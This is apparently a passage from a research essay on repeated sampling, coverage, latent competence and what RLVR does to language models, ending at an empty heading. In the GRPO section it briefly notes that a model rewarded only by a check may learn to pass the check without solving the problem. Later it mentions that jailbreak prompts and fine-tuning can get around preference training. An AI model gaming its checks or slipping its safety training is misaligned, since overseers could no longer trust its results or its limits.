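A better baseline is how often the same model succeeds without the information that defines the task. Li and colleagues tested this by rewording the problem descriptions. On the selected problems, 17.1% of samples were correct with the original description, 3.2% with a description of a related problem and 0.03% with an underspecified one. Success was therefore 570 times more likely with the full description than with the underspecified one, a difference of about 9 bits. Some of that difference may reflect details such as the input format, but those 9 bits are much closer to what people mean by competence at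 a task than the hundreds of bits that separate code from noise.

The division of credit depends heavily on the baseline:

| Success | Baseline | Total bits | From the model | From selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME answer with p = 0.001 | Random whole number from 0 to 999 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Contest program with p = 0.000001 | Random tokens, 40 of which must be right | 519 | 499 | 20 |
| AlphaCode's reworded problems, p = 0.171 | Same model, underspecified description | 11.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

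So the claim that the model supplies nearly everything holds when the comparison is random typing, but it may not hold when the comparison is fluent code written without the full task description. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million samples, and would solve it once in ten million without the full description. Understanding the task then accounts for about 3 bits and selection for about 20. The success would be weak evidence of competence at that particular problem, although the model's knowledge of programming would be real.

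### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The N-fold bound limits how much selection can raise the probability of any one output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution on average. To compute it, we divide each output's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the model, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that best-of-n returns.

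Researchers have commonly used this formula for it:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, which gives the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. To see where the formula comes from, rank all possible outputs by the verifier's score and let u be the share of the model's samples that score below a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) then obtains the formula by averaging the logarithm of that density:

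$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For a million samples, this is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits. It is slightly below the 20-bit limit because only the highest-scoring outputs become a million times more probable.

The divergence grows slowly with n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure the amount of optimisation, and notes that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation before results on the true objective began to decline. Changing the model's weights can therefore move its behaviour much further than selection can with a practical number of samples.

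Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound and can be far from the true value. Their simplest example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a verifier that scores 1 higher. With many samples, best-of-n almost always returns 1, which makes that output twice as probable. The true divergence therefore never exceeds one bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain any output twice. Long texts often meet that condition, but the derivation also assumes that the verifier gives every output a different score.

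Unit tests only sort samples into those that pass and those that fail, much like the verifier in the coin example. According to OpenAI's post, if someone keeps the first sample that passes, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the pass rate. On average, 0.73% of samples from the largest AlphaCode model passed the example tests. If that were the rate on every problem, the filter would contribute about 7 bits, whether the system drew a thousand samples or a million. Once a pool is almost certain to contain a passing program, more samples add nothing unless another step, such as clustering, chooses among the passing programs.

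### Response coverage

A problem with success rate p takes 1/p samples on average before the first success. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, average this number over prompts and call the result response coverage:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_x}\right]$$

Here p<sub>x</sub> is the probability that the model gives an optimal response to prompt x. The name is easy to confuse with coverage in the sense of pass@k, but unlike that measure, a smaller C is better.

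With a perfect verifier, best-of-N fails on a prompt only if all N samples are wrong. If p is the chance that one sample is correct, and C is the average of 1/p over the prompts, then the average failure rate is at most C/N, so C/ε samples per prompt are enough to bring it down to ε. For two problems with p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, C is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505. The bound then gives 10,100 samples for a failure rate of 5%, although about 2,300 are enough. If the model has no chance of solving one of the problems, C is infinite, even if the model solves all the others easily.

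A selection rule can only return an output that has been drawn, so a better rule doesn't remove the need for samples. Sriraman and Block prove that in some cases, even with perfect scores, any method that only draws and scores samples needs a number roughly proportional to how much rarer good outputs are under the model than under the target distribution the method is meant to match. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a similar lower limit for a class of reinforcement learning algorithms. The main alternative to these algorithms is a brute-force search over the model's parameters. Both results describe the worst case, so particular problems may be easier.

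Rare successes also demand a better verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define coverage relative to a target distribution π* of good responses:

$$C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

Here π is the model's own distribution. If the target is the model's own correct samples, the coefficient $C^{\pi^*}$ equals 1/p. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee an average quality closer to the target's than $\tfrac14\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, where ε<sup>2</sup> is the verifier's mean squared error on ordinary samples from the model. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the unavoidable worst-case shortfall is 0.025 with a coefficient of 100 and 0.25 with a coefficient of 10,000. A verifier that is accurate on typical samples can therefore be too inaccurate to find rare correct ones.

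### What next-token training does for rare outputs

All of this takes p as given. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why a model trained only to predict the next token should give good responses enough probability for selection to work. They define a coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=P_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y)}{\hat\pi(y)}\ge N\right]$$

π<sub>D</sub> is the distribution that produced the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. The profile is the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least N times too rare. These are the responses that best-of-N will tend to miss.

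Training reduces a different quantity, the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the KL divergence between the data and the model, plus a term that no model can reduce. The divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A low divergence implies a good profile, but the guarantee is poor for long responses because the divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response. The simple guarantee then requires over a billion samples to cover half of the responses in the data. For 400 tokens, it requires about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

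Chen and colleagues prove that the profile can be much better than this suggests. When a model gives a training example only 1/N of its true probability, the model's log-likelihood on that example is log N lower than the true distribution's. A model with many such examples would therefore fit the data worse than the true distribution does, and training would not produce it. The resulting limit on the profile improves with more training examples and does not explicitly depend on the length of the response.

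The loss can be very high even when the profile shows little missing coverage. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the event never appears in the training set, in which case the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the model fails to cover only 0.1% of the true probability.

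Chen and colleagues also trained models on a graph reasoning task with responses of different lengths. At the end of training, the KL divergence increased in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile did not vary with length. The coverage profile also predicted pass@N better at large N, and it sometimes worsened during training while the KL divergence kept improving.

The main theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained can match the data exactly, and that training finds the model with the best fit. The theory also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. For a simplified class of linear models, Chen and colleagues show that this method can bring back the dependence on length, and that rescaling the steps removes it.

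The hidden-competence argument depends most on the assumption that the training data already contain successful responses to the task with some minimum probability. Under this assumption, the theory explains why a model might retain abilities present in its data even if it rarely shows them. It gives no reason to expect good coverage of a task whose solutions are absent from the data.

### Davis's worry about longer programs

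Soon after AlphaCode appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis warned that longer programs might require far more samples. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Davis (2022) called the system an astonishing accomplishment but saw a large element of "monkeys typing Hamlet" in it, because even with remarkably good training it still needed many samples. He thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with program length, though only an experiment could settle it. If a 20-line program took a million samples, a 200-line program might take 10<sup>60</sup>.

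That figure treats a 200-line program as ten 20-line programs that must all be right at once, each with a chance of one in a million. Put another way, each line has the same independent chance r of being right, and p = r<sup>L</sup> for a program of L lines. The result is extremely sensitive to r:

| Chance that each line is right | p for 20 lines | p for 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>60</sup> |
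| 79% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

The first row is Davis's case. A million samples was AlphaCode's largest budget, but a typical solved problem needed fewer. With 1,000 samples per problem, AlphaCode solved about 60% as many validation problems as with a million. On the reworded problems, where 17.1% of samples were correct, the same extrapolation to ten times the length gives about 50 million samples instead of 10<sup>60</sup>.

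Later models belong in lower rows of the table. AlphaCode 2 matched the original AlphaCode with about 100 samples instead of a million, which corresponds roughly to the second row. Models now routinely write 200-line programs, often in one attempt. Davis's extrapolation therefore failed to predict what language models would be able to do, but his reasoning can still hold for a fixed model. Even if a model had a 99% chance of getting each line right, p for a 2,000-line program would be about 1 in 500 million.

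The assumption of independent lines is also doubtful. In the coverage theory, the important quantity for very flexible linear models is what Chen and colleagues call inherent variance, roughly the number of tokens where the text could really have gone another way. Much of a long program is routine once the programmer has chosen an approach, so doubling its length doesn't necessarily double the number of uncertain choices. In the worst case, though, inherent variance grows in proportion to length.

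Models can also correct themselves. Davis's calculation assumes that one bad line permanently ruins the program, but o3 could check its work within one sample, and a SWE-bench Lite session let a model edit its code repeatedly. A longer sample can therefore have a higher p, because the model can use the extra tokens to find mistakes. None of these results isolates the effect of length, since the models, tasks and chances to correct errors also differed.

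## Whether a rare success counts as an ability

Suppose a model produces a correct solution to a problem once in 1,000 samples. Step 3 of the argument from repeated sampling is that the competence behind that solution was in the model all along. Whether this is true depends on how the model reached the solution and on what "ability" means, a question philosophers debated long before language models.

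### A lucky throw and a missed putt

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that doing something once doesn't prove an ability to do it, since a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts this example. People can also fail at things they are able to do. In an example that goes back to J. L. Austin, a good golfer misses an easy putt that he presumably could have made.

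In a weaker sense, the darts player was able to hit the bull, since he did hit it. Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional one, which requires some control over the result. Coverage measures something close to simple ability, since a single success is enough. In another of Kenny's cases, he can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't pick a red one on request. Likewise, a program that guesses answers to AIME problems can always give some number from 0 to 999, but it can't give the right one on request.

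The "success view" in Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) is that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. The golfer sinks most easy putts and the darts player misses nearly every throw, so on this view, as expected, the golfer has the ability and the darts player lacks it. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, objects to measuring how fallible an ability is by the proportion of tries that fail. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, points out that a high success rate can still be luck. For example, anyone who rolls a fair die will usually get a number below six, without having any control over it.

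On the success view, a model has an ability if it would succeed when it tried. If every sample counts as a try, a model with a 0.001 chance of success per sample clearly lacks the ability on this view. Someone who believes the model has latent competence has to reply that most of the samples were not tries of the relevant kind.

### A conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) base their account on a similar idea. They begin with three requirements.

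The first is reliability. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. They illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and draws every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any text that a real language model produces, but they hold that it has very few abilities.

They also require an account to distinguish competence from performance. Someone who can spot a forged vase still has that ability in a badly lit room. Similarly, a model doesn't gain an ability when a better prompt raises its score, because its weights haven't changed. The remaining requirement, non-coincidence, is that accidental successes shouldn't count. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without adding.

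Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it aims at the task, though they don't insist on the word. Roughly, they count a model as able to do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling procedure, under which it reliably succeeds across versions of the task when it tries.

One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do a task is to check that its output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that has been told to output 57 fails the first half of the test, because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. Wrong answers can also pass, so a model can count as trying even when it fails.

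### Sorting a batch of samples

The test needs to be adapted for repeated sampling, because two samples can differ even when the prompt is identical. An experimenter could compare batches of samples, drawing 1,000 for a word problem, 1,000 with its numbers changed and 1,000 with only its wording changed. If the model is working on the problem, the distribution of answers should shift when the numbers change but stay mostly the same when only the wording does.

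Harding and Sharadin's protocol then discards the outputs that aren't tries and measures the success rate among the rest. Comparing batches doesn't identify which samples are tries, so a person or another model has to read them. Suppose 3 of the original 1,000 samples are correct. If 600 of the 1,000 are real tries, the model succeeds in 0.5% of its tries and lacks the ability. If 996 are refusals or irrelevant text and only 4 are tries, it succeeds in three out of four. That looks like an ability the model seldom shows, though with only four tries the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

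Whoever decides which samples count as tries shouldn't know which ones are correct. Otherwise they could easily count only the successes, and a single success would then be enough to credit a model with the ability.

### Three models with almost the same curve

The success rate alone can't show which situation a model is in. Imagine three models working on the same problem:

- The stepwise model must get ten steps right, with an even chance on each, so p is 1/1,024.
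- The rare-approach model begins with the right approach in 1 of 1,000 samples and then succeeds 90% of the time. Its other approaches never work, so p is 0.0009.
- The guesser picks one of 1,000 possible answers at random, so p is 0.001.

| Samples | Stepwise | Rare approach | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 59% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 93% | 95% |

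Distinguishing the stepwise model's success rate from the guesser's with reasonable confidence would take about 15 million samples from each. Even then, the results would show only that the rates differ slightly, not how either model reaches its answers.

Only the rare-approach model clearly fits the description "competence that the model seldom uses", but it doesn't easily qualify as able to solve the problem under Harding and Sharadin's analysis. The 999 samples with the wrong approach are also attempts to solve the problem, so they count as failures, and the analysis implies that the model can't solve it. The model can reliably carry out the right approach once it has started. A prompt that suggested this approach would raise its success rate to 90%, and the analysis allows a change of prompt. But the prompt would have to be general advice, such as a reminder to look for symmetry, because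 a hint written for this one problem would give away part of the solution.

### Ten steps at even odds

The stepwise model is harder to classify. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used the same example when discussing what the FrontierMath runs could not detect. He calculated that such a model has about an even chance of solving the problem within 709 samples, and wrote that he would still count the problem as "within reach".

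This makes sense as a forecast. If a later model got each step right 90% of the time instead of 50%, its single-sample success rate would rise from 0.1% to 35%, whereas the guesser has no steps to improve. The stepwise model is also much more useful to someone who can check each step separately, because they would need about 20 attempted steps on average to reach a solution, instead of about 1,000 complete samples.

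But a model can solve a problem in some samples without already having the ability to solve it. The stepwise model uses the same skill in every sample, and that skill usually isn't good enough. Kikkert discusses a translator who has a small risk of error in each sentence. Over a long text the risks add up, so a perfect translation may be too lucky to count as an exercise of ability. The stepwise model has a larger risk of error on each step than the translator.

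Suppose a model solves a ten-step problem once in 1,024 tries because it has an even chance of getting each step right. How much skill this shows depends on the number of plausible options at each step. If there are only two, the model is guessing, and a success is luck, like calling ten coin tosses correctly. If there are 1,000, random choice would get all ten steps right about once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries, so a success rate of 1 in 1,024 reflects a great deal of knowledge. That case seems best described as partial competence, which isn't latent because it is present in every sample.

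### Resampling from partway through

An experiment can separate the three models much more cheaply than counting successes. Take one correct sample, cut it off partway, and have the model continue many times from that point. If nothing else differs, the continuations should succeed at these rates:

| Part of the correct sample kept | Stepwise | Rare approach | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
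| First step | 0.2% | 90% | 0.1% |
| First five steps | 3% | At least 90% | 0.1% |
| Everything before the last step | 50% | At least 90% | 0.1% |

The guesser's reasoning has no connection with its answer, so keeping the reasoning doesn't make a correct answer more likely. An experimenter could tell the models apart by sampling 100 continuations from after the first step and 100 from just before the last. Finding the correct sample to continue from would take about 1,000 draws.

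The closest real example of the rare-approach pattern comes from *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Zhou and Li used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so they grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. On its own, the trained model completed a solution in the chosen group 1.8% of the time. When they supplied only the group's opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", this rose to 21.2%. Random choices after the opening would have succeeded 7.0% of the time, about a third as often.

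Zhou and Li also found 28 groups of solutions that an earlier version of the model had used but the later one never produced in 320 samples per problem. When given the opening, the later model completed them 52.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 35% to 70%). The later model mostly just didn't start these solutions, though sampling alone would have suggested that it couldn't produce them.

The experiment is limited evidence for the broader argument. The researchers chose an opening that leads to a solution, so the opening is itself a hint. In Countdown, it also leaves only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation, far less than a long proof. The earlier version had already managed the 28 groups, so they may have been easier than most. The missing item was a particular way of solving the puzzle, and the model could often solve it another way.

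The evidence from longer problems is more mixed. The two researchers gave a reinforcement-trained model first calculations that its base model had used but it had not. From these, the trained model reached valid solutions 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on a set of MATH problems. But these benchmarks include many problems that the trained model could probably have solved anyway, so the high rates don't show that the supplied calculations helped it solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

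A jump in the success rate partway through a sample can also be misleading. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut off the reasoning of two small models at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and drew four continuations from each point, with up to 1,024 tokens of further reasoning. The success rate often rose sharply at some point, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model had just found the key step, because a later continuation has less work left to fit into its 1,024 tokens. Bulut therefore also ran fresh attempts with as many tokens as the partial attempt and its continuation used together. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model met the criteria for a partial solution that helped more than starting afresh.

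The partial solutions were still useful, because continuing them worked better than starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could match the token budgets exactly. But with a larger budget, fresh attempts usually reached the same level of success, so the existing reasoning had mostly saved computation. The result doesn't rule out approaches as rare as p = 0.001, because Bulut picked problems of intermediate difficulty and drew only four fresh attempts at each budget. It does mean that experimenters need to give continuations enough tokens to finish and compare them with fresh attempts of equal total length.

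Wrong attempts can be cut up in the same way. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and drew 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples shown, success rates were high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low, apparently because of a single bad turn. Correct attempts are more useful for telling the three imaginary models apart, since all three could fail abruptly.

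The choice of cutting points affects both how much computation the experiment takes and what it can show. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimates the chance of success at every token, so the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the solution's length. A 2,000-token solution with 16 continuations per token requires about 32 million tokens. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) instead has the language model continue from the end of each "subthought" in its reasoning. That design would suit the stepwise model, since the cuts would fall between steps.

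### Changing the problem

A model that solves reworded versions of a problem at the same low rate may still be guessing, since the guesser gets every version right once in 1,000 samples. A better check is to change the numbers so that the correct answer changes, and look for the old answer. In 10,000 samples for the original problem, each of the three models gives the correct answer about 10 times. After the change, the guesser still gives the old answer about 10 times. The other two should almost stop giving it, unless it is a common mistake on the new problem.

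Changing the prompt can also bring out abilities that a model didn't show with the original wording. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. With this prompt it failed the perturbation test, because making the conclusion false didn't change the answer. When the prompt included four worked examples, the same model was right 82% of the time.

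The examples appear to have corrected a bias towards "yes". Without them, the model scored "yes" higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it scored "yes" above "no" in both cases. Villuri and colleagues then varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy depended strongly on the size of the bias, while the models' ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed far less.

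This is a fairly clear case of default behaviour hiding competence, but coverage could not have revealed it, because with only two possible answers a guesser also quickly reaches full coverage. The case also shows why failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Looking inside

The three models should also differ internally. The rare-approach model's internal activity might contain a trace of the right method even in samples that don't use it. Researchers usually look for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activity.

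In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for factual knowledge that models don't express. They gave three models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They added the true answer if the model hadn't produced it, then used a probe to score every answer for correctness. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples.

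If the probe is right, a model can fail in all 1,000 samples and still contain information that distinguishes the right answer, so hidden knowledge doesn't require rare successes. But recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Many people can pick an author's name from a list when they couldn't recall it unaided. And if every sample is wrong, a verifier has no correct answer to select.

Researchers also disagree about how much of this knowledge is hidden. Gekhman and colleagues found that probes ranked answers better than the models' output probabilities did, by a relative average of 40%, with a range from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. Villuri and colleagues tested logical conclusions and found most of the supposedly hidden information in the models' own output scores. They measured how often a valid conclusion scored above an invalid one. For the smallest model,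 this was 96% with a probe and 89% with the ordinary scores for "yes" and "no". For a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 99% and 98%. When models wrote their own answers, ten surface features of the text did at least as well as probes. These findings don't refute Gekhman and colleagues' study of factual knowledge, which used a different task and also compared its probes with output scores, but they are a reason to check simpler explanations first.

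A probe can also appear to detect success when it has only detected an easy problem. Bulut reconstructed a probe that reportedly predicted from the first four tokens whether an attempt would succeed. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time across different problems, but only 49.6% of the time, no better than chance, between attempts at the same problem. Any search for a rare approach therefore has to compare attempts at the same problem.

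### The model, or the model with its verifier

In Brown and colleagues' GitHub experiment, the system that combines the model, repeated attempts and tests has the ability to resolve 56% of the issues. Whether the model also has that ability depends on what counts as part of the model.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that scores possible next tokens, and they treat prompts, sampling procedures and content filters as background conditions. They justify this with what they call the fixed point perspective, on which a feature counts as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same in every evaluation. Verifiers vary from task to task, so on this view they aren't part of the model. If a developer always ran a model with the same built-in verifier, there would be more reason to count the verifier as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin regard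 the boundary between a model and its background conditions as largely a matter of convention.

Treating the verifier as a background condition creates a problem, however. Their analysis requires only that the model reliably succeed under some conditions when it tries, and drawing 10,000 samples and keeping one that passes looks like such a condition. The guesser would then succeed almost every time, and so would UNIFORM with an astronomically large budget. The perturbation test doesn't exclude them if an evaluator applies it to the selected output, because a perfect verifier selects a different answer when the numbers in the problem change and the same answer when only the wording changes.

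To learn anything about the model, the evaluator has to test the samples before selection. UNIFORM fails this test because its outputs don't depend on the prompt.

Harding and Sharadin's discussion of content filters supports this division. They say that if a perfect filter blocks every harmful output of some kind, the model and filter together can't produce such outputs, but the model keeps its general ability to do so. A verifier can instead give the combined system an ability that the model lacks. Philosophers sometimes call abilities narrow if they depend only on an agent's internal constitution, and wide if they also depend on its surroundings. When a reasoning model such as o3 checks its work within a single sample, the checking comes from its own weights and counts towards its narrow abilities.

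### A separation by definition

Harding and Sharadin required from the start that ability be distinct from performance. Any account that meets this requirement will separate ability from default behaviour, whatever models turn out to be like. Their account is therefore not independent support for the claim that competence and goals are separate, even where it fits that claim. For example, they argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences among its outputs, mostly leaves harmful abilities intact and makes the model try to use them less often.

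The evidence for their claim about training comes from experiments showing that jailbreak prompts can get around the training and that a little further fine-tuning can undo it. These findings would be just as informative under another definition of ability.

An extreme case also poses a problem for the definition. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could make a model try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think most people would say it had lost the ability. Keith Lehrer described a human version of the problem, in which a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if he chose to, but can't bring himself to make that choice.

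They suggest requiring that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success if it tried. For language models, they propose measuring an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that carry it out, so ability still depends partly on the sampling distribution. Suppose two models would each succeed 90% of the time after starting the right approach. The approach is slightly available to a model that starts it once in 1,000 samples, and hardly available to one that starts it once in a trillion.

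## What further training does to coverage

Further training changes a model's sampling distribution, and researchers can measure whether coverage changes with it. If training changed what a model usually does but not its coverage at large k, competence and default behaviour would look separable, as the argument from repeated sampling requires. If coverage also changes, training is affecting both together. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen coverage with 100 samples drop while single-sample success kept rising. Most of the later evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and researchers disagree about whether it only makes solutions the model could already produce more common or also adds new ones.

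### How RLVR works

A developer starts with problems whose answers a program can check. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model produces a group of samples, often eight, for each problem in a batch.
2. The verifier gives each sample a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program computes each sample's advantage, which is positive if the sample did better than its group's average and negative if it did worse.
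4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that samples with positive advantages become a little more likely and samples with negative advantages a little less likely.

The next group of samples comes from the adjusted model. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the advantage of sample i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is the sample's reward, $\bar r$ and σ<sub>r</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight samples are correct, those two each get an advantage of about 1.7 and the six wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that problem have no effect on the weights.

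GRPO therefore has trouble reinforcing rare solutions directly. With p = 0.001, all eight samples fail 99.2% of the time. Twenty passes through the training data would give 160 samples for the problem, and if p stayed the same, there would be only about a 15% chance that any were correct. Training on other problems can still raise p, because it also changes how the model responds to this one. The reward also depends only on the check, so a model may learn to pass the check without solving the problem.

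### Base models that overtake at large k

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a specialised maths model from the same family and Llama-3.1-8B. The six mathematical benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to the AIME. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but with more samples the base models overtook the trained models on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples.

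Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, report the same kind of crossover. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and tested it on MATH-500, which has 500 problems of the same type:

| Samples per problem | Coverage, base model | Coverage after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
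| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 64 | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely, without adding new ones. They limit this claim to realistic sampling budgets, since they accept that even random tokens would succeed with an astronomically large k. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. On Minerva, training raised the success rate on many problems towards 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved.

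Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 solutions from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probabilities, on average, to the tokens in a text. The perplexity of the trained model's solutions was about as low as that of the base model's most typical ones, which they take as evidence that the base model was already likely to produce them.

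That inference is weaker than it looks, because perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, perhaps where the solution switches to an unusual method, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% but makes the model a million times less likely to write the solution. The sampling settings could even rule out that token, because Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

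RLVR also tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which explains part of the crossover but apparently not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 samples per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. With each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, the trained model's single-sample success rate was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's coverage with 256 samples. So RLVR made the model reliable on only some of the problems the base model could occasionally solve.

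Guessing may explain some of the base models' lead on the AIME, because a model with more varied outputs produces more distinct guesses, but it can't easily explain the same crossover on programming problems. Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike RLVR, it raised coverage at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

### What 256 failures can show

Studies that disagree with Yue and colleagues usually look for problems that the base model never solved and the trained model did. Many of them draw 256 samples per problem, which leaves a lot of room for rare successes:

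| Single-sample success rate | Chance of no success in 256 samples |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 77% |
| 0.005 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.02 | 0.6% |

Suppose training raises p on a problem from 0.001 to 0.02. With a few hundred samples, the base model will probably miss the problem and the trained model will almost certainly solve it at least once, so the problem will look newly solvable. But the base model would have had a 63% chance of solving it with 1,000 samples. A twentyfold increase in p is a real improvement, but it is what we would expect if RLVR only made existing solutions more common.

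A simple control would be to draw another 256 samples from the base model and count how many of the previously unsolved problems it now solves. If each sample had a 0.001 chance of being correct on every one of these problems, the second batch would solve about 23% of them without any training. Without this control, comparing gains and losses still gives a partial check. If training had changed nothing, a problem would be as likely to go from unsolved to solved as the reverse, so the two counts should be about equal.

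Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems from three benchmarks. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 samples. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. They did not resample the base model, but they calculated how easily chance could produce such changes. If the probability of a correct sample stays the same and a problem has one correct sample across the batches taken before and after training, that sample is equally likely to be in either batch. If it has five, all five will fall in the second batch only 3% of the time. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had just one correct sample and only 3 had five or more.

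Chen and colleagues conclude that some of these gains are real, but their evidence is weak. The 3% figure applies to one problem chosen in advance, and they looked at hundreds. Among 100 problems with a constant p of 0.01, about one would go from no correct samples to five or more by chance. They also note that 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, or saved stages of training. This doesn't show that the gains are real either, because a problem with a constant p of 0.005 has a 28% chance of being missed at first and is then likely to be solved at each later checkpoint.

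The losses are much clearer. By the end of training, the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152, and the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times. Coverage with 256 samples therefore shrank, although the model may still be able to produce solutions that stopped appearing. In Zhou and Li's puzzle experiment, the trained model could often complete such solutions when given their openings.

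### Training that raised coverage

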